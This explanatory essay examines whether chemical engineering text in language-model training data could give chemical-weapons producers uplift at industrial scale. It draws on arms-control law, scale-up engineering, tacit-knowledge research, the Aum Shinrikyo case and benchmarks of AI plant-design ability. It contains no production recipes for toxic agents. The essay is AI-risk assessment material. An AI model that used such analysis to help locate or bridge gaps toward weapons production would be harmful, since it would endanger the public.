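# Does industrial engineering text in AI training data help anyone produce chemical weapons at scale?

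## What would it mean for engineering text to help someone make chemical weapons?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from an enormous amount of existing text, much of which its developers collect from the internet. Chemical engineers have published a good deal of what they know online, in patents, journal articles, textbooks, lecture notes and equipment makers' guides for customers. Nearly all of this material concerns ordinary goods such as paint, fertiliser, medicines and food. But it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and weapons-related uses, because a plant that makes a toxic chemical relies on much the same engineering as a plant that makes a harmless one. Partly for that reason, export controls, which governments use to restrict sensitive trade, cover some technical information as well as goods.

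Making a small amount of a toxic chemical in a laboratory is a different task from producing it in quantity. A model trained on industrial text might help someone move from the first to the second. Determining whether it does requires machine learning, chemical engineering and arms-control law, which each have their own vocabulary.

### Models, factories and the Convention

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the raw text. They can also remove chosen material before the model learns from it, which is called data filtering. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples from the remaining text (the pretraining data), typically by predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal connections whenever the prediction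 is wrong. This produces a very large set of numbers, from which the model can reproduce some passages almost word for word and others only in outline. Developers then train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples to make it a usable assistant. They may also connect it to other software, including web search, so a chatbot can sometimes read an engineering document while in use even if it never trained on it.

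Process engineering is the design and running of chemical production. A hobbyist can make a few bars of soap in a pot from fat and an alkali. A company that wants to sell ten tonnes a week needs to know how much material and heat will pass through each step, so its engineers simulate the process on a computer before anyone buys equipment. The reaction leaves soap mixed with water, glycerine and leftovers, and getting the soap out is called separation. Scale-up is the move from laboratory quantities to a small trial plant, called a pilot plant, and then to industrial quantities. It is hard enough to be a specialism of its own, because large vessels behave differently from small ones.

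The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, similarly distinguishes "production", which means forming a chemical through a reaction, from "processing", which means a physical step, such as purification, that leaves the chemical unchanged. Process engineering covers both kinds of step.

What counts as a chemical weapon under the Convention depends on purpose as well as substance. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes, which includes many industrial products. These chemicals and their ingredients are weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement and certain military uses that do not depend on toxicity. Munitions designed to release toxic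 chemicals, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions, also count as weapons. The Convention's lists of chemicals exist to guide inspection. The OPCW's plain-language guide, *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, calls the reliance on purpose the general purpose criterion and explains that a chemical on no list is still a weapon if someone means to use it as one.

A document about a listed nerve agent is easy to recognise in training data. But sorting engineering text into safe and dangerous requires a test other than the Convention's distinction between peaceful and hostile purposes, because a chapter on plant design can serve either purpose, depending on what the reader intends.

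### Why quantity matters

Even a permitted purpose protects a chemical only where the "types and quantities" fit it. A laboratory that keeps a few grams of a toxic compound to calibrate its detectors has an explanation for them, and the same explanation would not cover a full storage tank. Quantity also enters the Convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which leaves out plants with a production capacity below one tonne a year. (The exclusion does not make the product lawful: a smaller amount made for use as a weapon is still a weapon.)

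A pathogen can multiply in the people it infects and spread to others, so a small release can in principle cause a very large outbreak. Chemicals cannot multiply, so the harm a chemical can do is limited by the amount produced and released, as a chemist writes in *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post also cautions that some chemicals are dangerous at very low doses, so quantity is a poor guide to whether a single poisoning is possible. But quantity matters a great deal for mass casualties, which are the harms for which industrial know-how would be relevant.

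AI developers have drawn a different conclusion from the same contrast. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its account of how it manages severe risks, prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater, and Anthropic has given much the same explanation for its own early focus on biology. This is a reasonable ranking of worst cases, but developers who design tests around biology have little reason to examine the move from grams to tonnes. An organism that reproduces itself increases in quantity after release, whereas the producer of a chemical has to make the full amount.

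### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other public sources. Because it is a comparison, nobody can judge it from the model's answer alone. A detailed and alarming answer gives no uplift if the person would have found the same thing in an afternoon with a search engine, but there may be a lot of uplift in a dull answer that gets them past a mistake that would have delayed them for months.

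Researchers measure uplift by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do. They can't have participants do real weapons work, so they often use a surrogate task, which is harmless but requires a skill that would be dangerous to test directly. Other studies have participants write plans that nobody carries out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They distinguish "generative" uplift, where the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. The distinction fits chemical production well, since a person who has a working laboratory method and wants more of the product is revising.

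Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if the difference on some measure is statistically significant, is at least a tenth of the measure's scale, and appears in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. This rule makes false alarms less likely, but it also means that a model that only helped people improve existing plans would not count as giving material uplift, however much it helped.

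Measured uplift depends just as much on the choice of baseline. The comparison group in that study had a traditional search engine. OpenAI's framework compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. With a 2021 baseline, a new model's uplift includes everything chatbots have become able to do since then. If the baseline includes the capable models that anyone can now download, uplift is only what the new model adds to them. Two companies using different baselines could therefore report different amounts of uplift for the same model, and both results could be correct.

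What counts as help also depends on who is asking. Public discussion has centred on the lone novice, who is usually assumed to have some technical training. Anthropic writes of people with basic backgrounds in science and engineering, and OpenAI of anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Gupta and colleagues are more specific. Their chemistry participants had completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a major or minor in it, or had equivalent experience. The study's scenario gave the attacker $7,500 and asked for a plan covering production at both laboratory scale and larger scale. That budget could not pay for a factory, so the larger scale in this scenario is well short of industrial production.

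A trained chemist can run reactions and judge the results but may never have worked in a plant, so engineering text could teach them something important they lack. A funded group can rent premises and hire several specialists, but might still have nobody who has taken a product from the laboratory to production. A state with a chemical industry can call on experienced engineers and build trial plants, so a chatbot probably adds little. A state without one has more to gain, although it can also recruit abroad.

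Process engineering seems most likely to matter to the chemist and the funded group, who are far enough along to use it and may not already have it. Yet they fit poorly into the categories developers use. OpenAI's middle tier concerns novices making known biological or chemical threats. Its top tier concerns experts developing highly dangerous new ones, or a model completing the entire process of making a biological threat without human help. An expert who wants a much larger amount of a known chemical does not clearly fit either tier, and the lowest tier covers only minor help to experts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists still disagree over whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes existing experts more efficient. A study that recruits only novices cannot settle that question.

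### Four conditions

For engineering text in the training data to help someone produce chemical weapons at scale, four things have to be true together:

1. The text is in the model's pretraining data.

2. The model learns from it well enough to use it on a new problem.

3. The model gives the person something that other public sources would not have given them.

4. Lack of knowledge is what holds the person back.

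Suppose a soap maker who sells fifty bars a week from her kitchen wants to sell ten tonnes, and asks a chatbot how to set up the plant. The know-how she needs may exist only in a large soap company's internal manuals. Web crawlers never reached those manuals, so the model wasn't trained on them, and the chatbot gives her generalities or a confident guess. Alternatively, the manual may be public and the model may have trained on it but learned it badly, so that it can define every term and repeat the worked example but gets the sums wrong for a plant of a different size. Outsiders can seldom check directly whether a model was trained on a particular manual, because most developers publish little about their training data.

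Even correct calculations may help the soap maker very little if an equipment supplier offers the same ones in a free guide that comes up first in any search. If the advice is both correct and new to her, she may still go on selling fifty bars a week because she cannot afford the plant or has never run one. Running a plant takes tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that is hard to write down, and a manual conveys only part of it.

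If any one of these four conditions fails, the answer is no. The conditions are not independent, but if they were, and each had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%. Meeting one of them also makes another less likely to be met, because a model tends to learn best what many documents repeat, which is also what a person can most easily find without the model. The rare text that would add the most is the text a model is most likely to have missed or only partly learned.

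A model can provide uplift even if every fact it gives is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models let novices find and understand relevant public information faster than internet searches alone. That helps someone who would otherwise have given up after a week of searching.

The hardest condition to judge is whether lack of knowledge is what holds people back. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an advisory group to the organisation found that people trying to make highly toxic chemicals have historically needed extensive tacit knowledge, including experience of scale-up, and have also faced barriers in materials, equipment and supply chains. Text does little to overcome most of these obstacles. But the group also warned that AI planning tools and automated laboratories may reduce the need for human expertise, so the historical pattern may not last.

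Evidence from biology supports the same conclusion, although growing an organism and running a chemical plant take different skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautions in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that information alone may not be enough without practical requirements such as access to a laboratory. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), is based on the premise that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge.

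Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses while building an explosive. The case is good evidence that tacit knowledge can be a weaker barrier than experts suppose, but it is weaker evidence about industrial production, where a person has to get a process to work in large equipment and keep it working.

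## Why is producing a chemical at scale harder than making it in a laboratory?

A recipe that works in a small vessel can fail in a large one, even with the same ingredients in the same proportions. Some of the reasons are physical, and engineers can calculate their effects in advance. Others involve experience, money and organisation, which are harder to get from a document.

### What changes with size

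When beer ferments, for example, yeast give off heat as they turn sugar into alcohol. Brewers have to remove that heat because temperature affects the flavour. *Fermentation Systems For Nanobrewers*, a Brew Your Own article for very small breweries, gives a figure that works out to about 0.3 watts per litre when fermentation is fast.

If a home brewer replaces a 20-litre vessel with a tank of the same shape that is ten times as tall, wide and deep, the tank holds 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as much beer, or 20,000 litres. But its surface is only 10 × 10 = 100 times as large, because area has only two dimensions. Each litre in the tank has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat.

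Each litre still gives off as much heat as before, so the small vessel produces about 6 watts and the tank about 6,000, as much as three electric heaters. Heat passes through a wall roughly in proportion to the wall's area and the temperature difference across it. If the beer in the small vessel settles at 2°C above room temperature, the beer in the tank would have to reach about 20°C above it to lose heat as fast as the yeast produced it, and it would spoil well before then.

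Small fermenters can often cool in the open air, while most larger ones have jackets or coils that carry chilled liquid. Brew Your Own describes an exception, a San Francisco brewery whose fermenters held about 100 barrels each (nearly 12,000 litres) and had no jackets or coils because they were shallow and open. But shallow tanks take up a lot of floor space, so brewers who want more volume usually buy taller ones.

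Fixing one problem can also cause another. *Scaling Up Food Processes*, from the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), considers a cooking kettle that has become too large to heat or cool through its sides. Coils inside the kettle add surface for heating and cooling, but they may change how the contents mix and can be hard to clean. A separate heat exchanger avoids these problems but needs a pump and more piping, and costs more. Either way, somebody has to choose, install and learn to run equipment that the smaller kettle didn't need.

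Mixing depends on the size of the equipment. In a chapter on food processing, Valentas, Levine and Clark describe the common mistake of mixing a product for ten minutes in a pilot plant, then using the same time and speed in the full-sized one. Lecture notes from Universiti Malaysia Pahang sort industrial steps by how well engineers can predict the effects of a change in scale. Heat exchangers and distillation are fairly easy to calculate, reactors are difficult but possible, and steps that handle powders or other particles are very difficult and can seldom be calculated. A textbook, or a model that had learned from one, would be most useful for the first group and least useful for the last.

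### How well professionals do

Experienced companies still run into trouble after their engineers have done these calculations. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected data from 34 companies on 44 plants in North America, most of which used some technology new to commercial production. The companies spent an average of 25 months on research and development, 14 on defining the project, 20 on detailed engineering, 24 on construction and 7 on start-up. Some stages overlapped, so a typical project took less than the 90-month total, but it still took years.

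The new plants averaged about 40% of their intended output in the first three months. They reached about 63% by the third quarter of the year and improved little after that. Companies usually plan on at least 85%, and 22 of the 43 plants with production records missed that target in their second six months.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty of copying an established process, because the plants with the most new technology did worst. The companies also judged success commercially, and a plant that runs at 40% of capacity may lose a lot of money while still making the product.

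Merrow and colleagues then looked for what the successful plants had in common. Engineers can take their figures for the material and heat passing through each step from measurements at earlier plants, or calculate them from theory. The larger the share that came from earlier plants, the better the new plant performed. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and it was the strongest among the eight measures of novelty tested. It doesn't control for other differences between plants, and those with plenty of earlier data were also less innovative in other ways. Even so, it suggests that theory was a poor substitute for measurements from real plants.

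### What a document can carry

Scholars contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, a Physics Today article about how countries train a nuclear workforce, quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy.

Plant records are explicit but private, which complicates the debate about AI and tacit knowledge. The companies in the 1981 study released theirs only under nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders who obtained the records could read them, so the obstacle is confidentiality.

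In the brewery, the heat calculation is public and anyone can repeat it. Some company's logbook probably records how a particular recipe behaved in a particular tank last winter. A brewer who can tell from the smell and the foam that a batch is going wrong learned to do so by standing next to many tanks, and may find it hard to explain.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes personal skill from what she calls communal knowledge, which a team builds up together and no member fully possesses. This knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. She adds another kind that lies in an organisation's habits and in how it arranges work. She writes about biological weapons, but the point applies at least as well to factories. A home brewer can do everything alone, but a large plant needs people who can hand over a half-finished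 batch at the end of a shift without losing track of it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that written instructions describe what worked in one place, with that place's equipment, supplies and staff, so anyone who uses them elsewhere has to adapt them.

### Barriers that are not knowledge

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country would need to build nuclear weapons. The list includes several kinds of specialist, but also nuclear material, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Chemical production does not need all of this, but a group that wants to produce any chemical in quantity still has to find materials, equipment, premises and staff.

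Scaling up is expensive and risky for lawful manufacturers too. Merrow and colleagues put the cost of engineering design, before construction begins, at 10% or more of the cost of building a plant. The US National Institutes of Health guidance *Manufacturing Scale Up Drugs and Biologics* (2024) warns developers of biological drugs that an error in scaling up can cause serious setbacks or complete failure.

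A process is also harder to run safely at scale. Willmot writes in *Safety by Design* that most of the risks of scaling up come from changes in how a process loses heat, and that the consequences in ordinary manufacturing can be fatal. Companies manage these risks with specialist tests, trained operators and outside consultants.

Secrecy makes most of these problems worse. A brewery can ring its supplier, advertise for someone who has run a similar tank, or pay a consultant to find out what went wrong. People hiding what they make can do much less of this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secret programmes also tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning, to avoid detection. Export controls push these programmes to buy parts from many sources, and the parts may not work together. Fixing that takes further experiments, which expose more gaps in what the group knows.

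A shortage of equipment can therefore lead to a shortage of knowledge. Information can also lower the barriers of money and time, since someone who knows more may waste less of both. For example, a brewer who has learned from a text how to calculate the cooling a tank needs still has to buy a chiller, but will buy the right one first.

### The historical record

The best-studied attempt by a group outside government was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) that most of the officials and experts they interviewed put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000. The cult could afford its own laboratories and factory buildings. It set up laboratories for biological weapons in 1990 and worked on both biological and chemical weapons from 1991, according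 to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

The outcome was two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The toll was terrible, but small for an organisation with so many members and several years to work.

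*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programme through interviews and letters with its former leaders. According to Global Security Newswire's report on the findings, senior members did much of the daily work themselves and exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The Japanese police pursued the cult laxly, but their occasional actions frightened it into shelving its weapons programmes several times. A model that answered technical questions well would not have fixed the cult's management or prevented these interruptions.

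People draw different lessons from this. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) treats the cult as proof that a terrorist group can produce such weapons on its own. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, from the security non-profit NTI, covers the cult's biological work and finds reasons for both comfort and concern. It attributes the cult's failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and says later groups may be less inept.

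Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a state programme that makes a useful contrast, although it was biological rather than chemical. A Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a production site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Production there took five years to achieve. The staff could not manage it until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the instructions to the new site then took another three years of experiments. The programme had these difficulties despite having government money, trained staff, no need to hide from the police, and better documents than any outsider is likely to find.

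Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Aum shows that a group outside government can make and use a chemical weapon, but that could have happened whether the barriers stop half of all such groups or nearly all of them. Groups that gave up early or were never caught may have left no public record. Much of the evidence about Aum comes from former members, who had reasons to present themselves in a certain way. Both programmes began before most people had internet access, let alone chatbots, so they don't show how much good technical advice on demand would have helped.

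### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards practical experience as the lasting barrier. She sees AI advice as simply more explicit information, and the Soviet case as evidence that such information achieves little without people who have done the work. She argues that users without training cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and that even correct advice does not give them laboratory skill. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to check it by experiment.

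Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. In an earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they wrote more bluntly that assessments "mistakenly assume" that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They also objected that existing tests overlook the help AI can give to people who are already skilled.

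*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary published by a University of Virginia researcher, explains that Brent and McKelvey start from the definition that knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They divide skilled work into separate capabilities, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can give verbal guidance on each. They support this with conversations in which three models from 2024 gave what Brent and McKelvey judged to be accurate guidance on a virology laboratory task.

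Part of this disagreement is about what "tacit" means. A patient and well-read adviser can remove much of the barrier if the word only means that nobody has yet written something down, but not if it means what a team can do together after years of practice, which no amount of explanation can supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to the narrower meaning because, although she accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, she thinks analysts mistake that part for the whole.

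The remaining disagreement is a factual one about whether a determined person can become competent without a teacher. The Norwegian extremist in Brent and McKelvey's paper had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online sources, so it can happen. But according to the same summary, his notes indicate that written instructions were not enough, and that he had to choose between alternatives and deal repeatedly with unexpected problems. His case therefore weakens the claim that such skill has to pass from person to person, but does little to weaken the claim that it takes practice.

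Other writers take positions in between. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, and Harvard's Belfer Center expects language models to substitute for some of the knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain.

Brent and McKelvey's argument is about biology, and their Norwegian case is a single small project. Producing a chemical at scale differs from both, and the differences do not all support the same side of the debate.

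The first difference is that large equipment allows far fewer attempts, and someone learning by trial and error needs many. A home brewer who ruins 20 litres loses an evening and some malt, and can try again at the weekend. A brewery that ruins 20,000 litres loses a thousand times as much malt and perhaps several weeks' use of a tank. For a group in hiding, each failure may also mean another purchase or another accident that somebody could notice.

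Large-scale production also usually needs several people, so it depends more on communal knowledge, which a lone worker can do without. Brent and McKelvey could reply that a model might help to coordinate a team, but their Norwegian case does not test this because the man worked alone.

Evidence from chemistry, however, supports Brent and McKelvey. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) studied 23 projects in which drug companies developed manufacturing processes. For drugs made by traditional chemistry, companies that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished development sooner. For biotechnology drugs, the extra emphasis did not seem to save time. Pisano's explanation is that chemists understand their processes well enough to solve many production problems before moving to the factory, whereas biotechnology was still closer to an art.

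If that is right, the history of biological weapons leads people to overestimate how much chemical production depends on hands-on experience. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led the Aum study, similarly said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas someone making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe if they are "appropriately trained". That condition is important because chemists get much of their practical skill from training.

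Differences in practical experience help reconcile Pisano's result with the 1981 study, in which plants designed largely from theory performed badly. The companies Pisano studied had deep practical knowledge of chemical processes as well as theory, and could tell which laboratory results would carry over to the factory. Many of the plants in the 1981 study used steps that nobody had run commercially. Neither study included people who knew the theory but had no industrial experience, which is the situation of a chemist working from published text.

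The need for practical experience is probably a weaker barrier in chemistry than in biology, but a stronger one in a plant than at a laboratory bench. Brent and McKelvey are right to challenge assessments that rely on it to stop a trained chemist from making a small amount of something. It is a better reason to doubt that the same chemist could produce tonnes. But some of what the chemist lacks is ordinary published engineering, which a model could supply if it has learned the subject well enough to do the calculations for a plant that its training data doesn't describe.

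## What process engineering do language models learn, and how well do they apply it?

Language models now do well on textbook chemical engineering and can draft much of the design for a familiar kind of plant. It is harder to say how much of this ability comes from engineering text, because developers rarely describe their training data in enough detail and the systems researchers test also depend on extra training, reference material and other software.

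### What is public and what stays private

A web crawl can collect patents, papers, theses, lecture notes and product manuals, but outsiders seldom know how much of this text remains after a developer cleans the data. More is known about two corpora (collections of training text) made specially for chemistry, because their makers published a breakdown of the contents.

In *From lab to fab*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe ChemELLM, a chemical engineering model from the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics and the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK. They started with Spark, a general model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained it further on 1.06 million papers, 5.79 million patents and 1,200 textbooks, which came to about 19 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They then fine-tuned it (trained it on examples of the task) with 2.75 million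 questions and answers, which added another billion tokens.

Patents outnumber papers in this corpus by more than five to one. A patent has to explain how an invention works, but its owner doesn't have to publish the results of trying it in a factory. The team's software also made mistakes when converting PDFs to text, and was 90% accurate on a sample of 100 papers. Such mistakes matter more in engineering than in most subjects because one misread number or unit can make a calculation wrong.

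*ChemPile* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) is a larger corpus of about 77 billion tokens, which anyone can download. Little of it concerns factories. About 44 billion tokens are facts about chemicals converted from database entries into text, 18 billion are computer code and 14 billion come from scientific papers. Textbooks, lectures and practice problems make up 130 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the total, and chemical engineering is only one of their subjects. A model can still learn a lot from a small share, because textbooks are dense and other documents repeat the standard methods. But a large chemistry corpus can contain very little process engineering.

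Companies keep most of their operating procedures, fault records, plant measurements and detailed drawings private. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) describes a company's private simulation of a crystallisation process, which combines equations from basic physics with parameters fitted to make the results realistic. A student could find equations of this kind in a library, but not the company's parameters.

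There is also no large public collection of industrially relevant flowsheets, the diagrams that show how material moves between the main pieces of equipment (Laub, Bosetti and Bardow, 2026, *Text-to-flowsheet*). Even inside a company, the information about a plant is scattered across drawings, simulation files, datasheets and layouts in different formats, and retiring engineers are taking tacit knowledge with them (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026, *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*).

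### What developers disclose

No comparable breakdown exists for the models that most people use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 measures of openness. The average was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the measures and the list of companies, but several companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while a middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

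Downloadable models are only partly an exception. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, and the average release met 8.9. Most developers gave the size of their training data, but only three releases came with an adequate breakdown by domain. All three were from projects that also publish their data and code. None of the 27 releases that offered little beyond the finished model included an adequate breakdown.

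Newer releases were often less informative than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive models in the same family, Islam and Zaman found that disclosure fell in 11 and rose in 6. Meta, for example, named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave their proportions, but gave only broader descriptions for later versions.

A developer could meet all of these criteria without revealing how much process engineering its data contains, because the subject would be a small part of a larger category such as science. Outsiders therefore have to infer what a model has learned from what it can do. But a good test score may partly reflect questions the model has already seen, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses.

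### Textbook problems

Engineering thermodynamics deals with heat, pressure and work in machines, and chemical engineers study it early in their training. *ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026) tested six models on 293 thermodynamics problems, which they had to solve without other software. The easiest required finding a property such as the density of steam under stated conditions. The hardest required a full analysis of a system such as a power station, with up to 60 numerical steps.

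Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score (94.1%) and MiniMax M2.5 the lowest (73.0%). The gap was much wider on the hardest problems, where Opus scored only 3 points lower than on the easiest ones, but MiniMax fell from 85% to 53%. A model can evidently memorise a lot of engineering data without being able to use it reliably.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a broader test, ChemEBench, to evaluate ChemELLM. Its 2,835 questions cover 101 tasks in 15 categories. Its three levels cover basic knowledge, molecules, and professional skills in areas such as equipment, separation, safety and plant construction. ChemELLM scored 72.9 out of 100, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 70.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview with 65.8.

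ChemELLM's lead over DeepSeek-R1 has little to do with engineering. On the questions about molecules, such as translating between two ways of writing a chemical's structure, ChemELLM scored 50 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 15. Judging from the published scores, these questions make up only about 7% of the test, but without them the two models would be practically tied. On the professional questions, ChemELLM scored 74.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.5.

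It did worse on calculations, coming fifth with 64.9, while OpenAI's o3-mini came first with 77.6. Only 180 of the questions were calculations, and nearly half were multiple choice or true-or-false. Someone enlarging a process has to calculate figures for a particular plant, so the calculation scores are probably a better guide to a model's usefulness than the overall ranking. The ranking is also out of date, since its newest general models date from early 2025.

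### Whole processes

Laub and colleagues tested whether a model could turn a written description of a process into a flowsheet. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, reference-work descriptions of 30 ways to make common industrial chemicals, using software that broke the job into steps. Fifty experts drew 101 flowsheets from the same descriptions, with 15 minutes for each.

For most of the processes, the automated flowsheet resembled the experts' drawings about as closely as those drawings resembled one another. A statistical test across the whole set found no significant difference between the two levels of similarity. This is strong evidence that a modest model can read engineering prose as well as a professional working quickly. It is weaker evidence about design, because the descriptions already set out the process, and the scores measured agreement between drawings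 rather than whether a plant would work. The automated system also had thermodynamic calculations that the experts lacked.

Srinivas, Gupta and Runkana (2025), in *AutoChemSchematic AI*, tried the more difficult task of generating descriptions of a plant's equipment and controls for products that were not in their system's data. They compiled a database on the manufacture of 1,020 chemicals, used it to train and support two very small models, and kept back another 100 chemicals for testing. They report that their system was more accurate than the alternatives they tried, worked for the unseen chemicals and produced descriptions that passed checks in a process simulator.

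The test has two weaknesses. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku generated the reference answers, so a high score partly means that a small model's answers matched a larger model's, and both could be wrong. A chemical missing from the database may also have appeared in the small models' initial training text, so it may not have been new to them.

By late 2026 a model could attempt most of the design work for a chemical plant. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to design one that makes ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser, from natural gas. In about 28 hours it produced a simulation, piping diagrams, a 3D layout, equipment datasheets, a hazard study and a cost estimate. The design sessions cost $224 in model usage fees. The design passed all the automated checkpoints for the early stages and three of the five for the detailed stage. Most of the figures Schweidtmann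 compared with published values for ammonia plants were within or close to the expected range.

The design is still preliminary. Three of its eight pressure-relief valves had no calculated capacity, and no independent engineer has reviewed it. Other sessions of the same model reviewed the work and sent parts back 13 times. They found real engineering mistakes, but they may miss some of the same errors as the designer because they have the same training. Schweidtmann intervened eight times during the main stage, counting the original instructions.

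Ammonia is also an easy case in one respect, since few processes are better documented and the instructions specified the route. Schweidtmann expects models to have more trouble with new processes. A model may reuse a familiar design when another would be better, and simulation software needs measured data that a new process doesn't yet have.

Schweidtmann and Demeyer hope that tools like this will let regions with few engineers design plants that now depend on scarce specialists. That would benefit ordinary industry. If the tools become reliable enough for people who can't check the results, they would also help a state or a funded group that has chemists but no experienced process engineers.

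### How much of this comes from engineering text?

To measure what engineering text contributes, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes it. None of these studies did that, but several changed another factor and kept the rest the same.

*CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison. It describes a system that sets up process simulations from written requests and diagrams. The system runs on fairly small models that anyone can download, some of which the team fine-tuned for particular tasks. The team tested it on 82 requests held out of training, then removed one component at a time. The table compares some of their results with those of other studies.

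| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Zhang and colleagues: full system, then without fine-tuning | 91.5% of tasks completed, then 36.6% |
| Supplied engineering knowledge | Zhang and colleagues: full system, then without this material | 91.5% of tasks completed, then 0% |
| Surrounding software | Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5 mini in seven different arrangements | 54.9% to 79.3% of tasks completed |
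| Breaking the job into steps | Laub and colleagues: one request for the whole flowsheet | No usable flowsheet in 22 of 30 cases |
| Model size | Laub and colleagues: a model with 8 billion parameters | No usable flowsheet in 19 of 30 cases |
| Chemistry text | Mirza and colleagues: one model before and after fine-tuning on ChemPile | Score on a chemistry test 9% higher |

The material that Zhang and colleagues removed included the simulator's own rules, such as which connections it allows. A model could understand the process and still produce something that the simulator would reject, so the 0% does not mean that the models had learned no engineering. The result does show that reference material can fill large gaps left by training. This limits what removing engineering text from training data could achieve, because a user may be able to supply the same text later.

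General commercial models did worse in Zhang and colleagues' system than the smaller fine-tuned ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 45.1% of the tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 28.0%. This is not a fair ranking, because the team designed the system around its own models and neither commercial model was its developer's strongest. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning on a specific task can matter more than general ability.

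*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,078 chemistry tasks and found that stronger models gained more from access to specialist software, although even they did not use it reliably. An estimate of how much software helps one model may therefore be wrong for another.

Zhou and colleagues made ChemELLM by training an existing model, Spark, on 19 billion tokens of engineering text from papers, patents and books, but they left Spark out of the ChemEBench comparison. The published results therefore don't show how much of ChemELLM's score came from that text, how much from Spark's general ability, and how much from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning questions had the same five formats as the test, which probably raised the score.

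Other results from the same benchmark suggest that specialised text has a limited effect. When Zhou and colleagues included three worked examples with each question, DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 72.4, while ChemELLM scored 72.7. Three smaller models that other teams had trained for chemistry came last, with scores between 20 and 31. Size alone does not explain the ranking either, because Meta's Llama 3.1 has as many parameters as ChemELLM and scored only 45.

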